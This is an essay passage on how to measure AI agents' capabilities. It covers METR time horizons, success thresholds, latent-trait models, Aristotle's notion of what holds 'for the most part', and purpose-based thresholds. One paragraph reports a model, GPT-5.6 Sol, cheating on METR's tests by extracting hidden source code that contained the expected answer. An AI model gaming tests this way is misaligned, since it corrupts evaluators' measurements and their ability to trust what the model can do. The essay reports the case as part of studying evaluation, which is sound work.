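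Opus 4.6 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 per cent and trails it at 80, but this is not strong evidence that the threshold changes which model is ahead. The margins of error overlap at both thresholds, and the reversal can occur only because METR gives each model its own *β*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a curve with the same *β* for every model predicted unseen results better on nearly all of their measures. With a shared *β*, the two horizons differ by the same factor for every model, so no two models can change places. A shared *β* could change the size of the gap between 17.4 and 3.1 hours but couldn't remove it, because any curve that slopes downwards gives a shorter horizon at 80 per cent.

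A 50 per cent horizon also doesn't show whether a model is erratic or steady. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. In 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if each attempt had been independent and had the success probability that the curve predicted. Real models are thus closer to the steady model on these tasks than the curve alone would suggest.

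When models break the rules of a test, the success criterion can matter more than the threshold. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. For the same set of runs, the 50 per cent horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

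Longer horizons are becoming difficult to measure. METR considers its figures unreliable above 16 hours, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved. The estimates of how long people take on the tasks add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling rate changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more certain than the individual figures.

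### Estimating ability and difficulty together

One way to avoid thresholds might be to measure the ability behind the scores. Psychologists and examiners have long done this with latent-trait models, also known as item-response theory. Raw scores can mislead when people answer different questions, since five correct answers to hard questions show more ability than five correct answers to easy ones. But an examiner can't tell which questions are hard without knowing the ability of the people who got them wrong. A latent-trait model estimates ability and difficulty together by finding the values that best fit all the results.

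In the simplest version, a person or AI with ability *a* passes a question of difficulty *d* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *d*))).

If the ability is 1, the probability of success is 73 per cent at a difficulty of 0, 50 per cent at a difficulty of 1 and 12 per cent at a difficulty of 3. The probability depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero to mark a point at which ability begins.

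Nguyen and Fithian applied a fuller version to METR's 228 tasks. It estimates each task's difficulty, using human completion time as a predictor, and allows for the tendency of tasks of the same type to be hard for the same models and of repeated runs of one model on one task to give similar results. They found that difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold improvements. Their curves predicted results on unseen types of task better than METR's method did.

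When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the estimated abilities to match METR's chart, the two sets of figures were almost identical. They suggest that METR's method may be estimating general ability at software tasks, which is worth knowing but isn't a length of time. They also mention the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI uses a similar technique to combine many benchmarks into one score. The index covers more kinds of work, but its units are harder to interpret than minutes and hours.

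A latent ability resembles an Aristotelian capacity in that it belongs to the model rather than to a single performance, stays the same from one task to the next, and helps to predict what the model will do. But it only summarizes how a group of models did on a group of tasks, and doesn't identify anything in the weights that produces the results. A single number may also be too simple a summary. In the formula above, a model with greater ability should do better on every task, but Kimi-K3 did better than GPT-6 Astra in retail and much worse in the bank's IT department.

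An ability score also doesn't establish how much ability is enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The two models in the title were at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee. The index could rank the models, but what counted as adequate work depended on what Epoch wanted done.

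### Aristotle on what holds for the most part

Aristotle did not think that a capacity must produce its result every time. This weakens the statistical objection, which is that his distinction needs a yes or a no, whereas evaluators find only probabilities. In Epsilon, the sixth book of the *Metaphysics*, he distinguishes what happens always and necessarily, what happens "for the most part", and what happens by accident. Heat in midsummer is usual, for example, but a wintry day in midsummer is an accident. Honey-water benefits people with fever for the most part.

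In the same passage he says that arts and capacities produce the things that happen always or for the most part, but that no definite art or capacity produces accidents. A cook who wants only to please may happen to make something healthy, but doesn't do so by the art of cookery. Aristotle would therefore see nothing odd in a doctor who has the art of medicine and cures 80 per cent of her patients, since he expected most arts to succeed less than 100 per cent of the time.

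The passage gives less support for treating rare successes as evidence of a capacity. A model that adds up one invoice in 20 correctly doesn't succeed for the most part, so a strict reader could call each success an accident and deny the model even a weak capacity. But Aristotle observes that exceptions can have rules of their own. If honey-water fails at the new moon, then it fails at the new moon always or for the most part. Similarly, the model may usually succeed with invoices of only three lines, and would then have a capacity for short invoices. If no such pattern exists, there may still be a regular result across batches of attempts. A model with a 5 per cent success rate will produce at least one correct total in 99.4 per cent of batches of 100, so a user who can check the totals will, for the most part, find a correct one. This extends Aristotle's remark well beyond his example,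 but it explains why a steady 5 per cent success rate differs from one lucky guess.

"For the most part" also doesn't set a precise threshold. Commentators disagree about whether Aristotle means a high frequency or what happens by nature when nothing interferes. Even if he means frequency, succeeding more than half the time would be good for a treatment if no other worked as well, but terrible for landing aircraft.

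### What a purpose adds to the numbers

A purpose can supply the missing threshold, sometimes by simple arithmetic. Suppose each success is worth *G* to a company and each failure that nobody catches costs it *L*. Using the model pays if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is to say if

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If a correct refund saves £2 of staff time and a wrong one costs £18, the company needs a success rate above 90 per cent. If staff read every draft before it goes out, so that a wrong one costs only £2 of their time, a rate above 50 per cent is enough. The model and its success rate might be the same in both cases.

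Purpose also determines the mix of tasks. Harding and Sharadin point out that any claim about an ability needs a set of test cases as well as a rule for success, and that the right set depends on where people will use the model. If a model will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, a good test should contain a high proportion of those reviews. METR (2026) wrote that enlarging its own suite of tasks had shown how important it is to define the distribution of tasks one wants to measure.

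Even with a fixed list of tasks, a model's success rate depends on how much each task counts. METR's 228 tasks fall into 79 families of similar tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian compare three ways to weight them. Suppose one family contains nine tasks, another contains one, and a model passes the nine and fails the one. If every task counts equally, the model scores 90 per cent. If every family counts equally, it scores 50 per cent. METR compromises by weighting each family by the square root of its size, which gives these families weights of 3 and 1 and the model a score of 75 per cent. All three weightings are valid, and Nguyen and Fithian treat the choice among them as a choice about which population of tasks the score should describe.

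The effect can be large when people apply a score to a different kind of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Extrapolation accounts for some of the gap, and the companies' work is messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic marking. METR may therefore have measured its own tasks correctly, but the comparison shows that a horizon means little unless one knows which tasks it covers.

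Testers have to make a similar decision about the test conditions. Li and colleagues gave every model the same system prompts and a cooperative simulated user who never changed his mind. That suits a comparison of models, but a travel company whose customers change their minds would want to test with simulated users who do too.

### Could a full profile do without a purpose?

A defender of success rates can reply that these choices arise only because people insist on a single number. An evaluator could instead publish the success rate for every task, under every set of conditions, by every criterion anyone might care about. A retailer and a bank could then apply their own weights and thresholds. The evaluator would not have to know what either wanted, and nobody would need to agree on what the model is for.

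This is a good reply, and evaluators already have some of the tools for it. Nguyen and Fithian regard the whole curve of success against task length as a more complete summary than the 50 per cent horizon. They judge the curves with a score that depends on a threshold *q*. The penalty is *q* when a curve wrongly predicts success and 1 − *q* when it wrongly predicts failure, so a high *q* suits someone for whom misplaced trust is especially harmful. By plotting the score for every *q* between 0 and 1, they can see whether one curve is better whatever the user's threshold. Similarly, if one AI model did at least as well as another on every task, under all conditions and by every criterion, it would be the better model for any purpose that requires success at those tasks.

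A profile would also distinguish most of the cases that look the same under a single rate. It would separate the erratic model from the steady one, and model A, which needed only the right instruction to total invoices, from model B, which no instruction helped. If it used one criterion for an understandable letter and another for a good one, it would also record the difference between doing a thing and doing it well. To that extent, success rates can serve the same purpose as the two senses, because the profile would contain the facts that the two senses describe.

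No evaluator can test everything, though, and more runs don't make up for missing tasks. Milletarì and Kundu show this by splitting the uncertainty in an average into two parts. If a tester draws *M* tasks at random from the population she cares about, the variance of her average is

(*τ*² + *σ*²) / *M*,

where *τ*² measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks and *σ*² is the average variance left within each task by the limited number of attempts. More attempts reduce *σ*² but leave *τ*² as it was. With 100 tasks and ten attempts at each, the margin (one standard error) for the erratic model is about 1.6 percentage points, and a thousand attempts at each would reduce it to about 0.2. For the steady model it is 5 points however often she repeats the tasks, because all of the uncertainty comes from which tasks she happened to draw. And if she did not draw them at random, even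 this calculation fails, since no number of attempts corrects for an unrepresentative mix.

Someone therefore has to choose what goes into the profile, and will choose with some use in mind. METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks because METR wants to know about risks from autonomous AI. A defender can fairly answer that all measurement is selective. People measure the temperature of bathwater for comfort, but the water has that temperature whatever they want. Likewise, once the tasks, conditions and criteria are fixed, a model's success rate is a fact about the model that doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. Choosing what to measure requires only some reason for interest in it, which is a much weaker requirement than a single agreed purpose.

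The figures in the profile aren't enough to reach a verdict such as "it can do the job". The first question on Nguyen and Fithian's list for judging a measure of capability is whether solving the tasks makes an AI capable "in the sense that we wish". Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Kimi-K3 is ahead on every measure, so neither is the better agent on the basis of its profile alone. A retailer who can check the results and try again has good reason to choose Kimi-K3, while a bank that wants the same IT request handled correctly every time has good reason to choose GPT-6 Astra.
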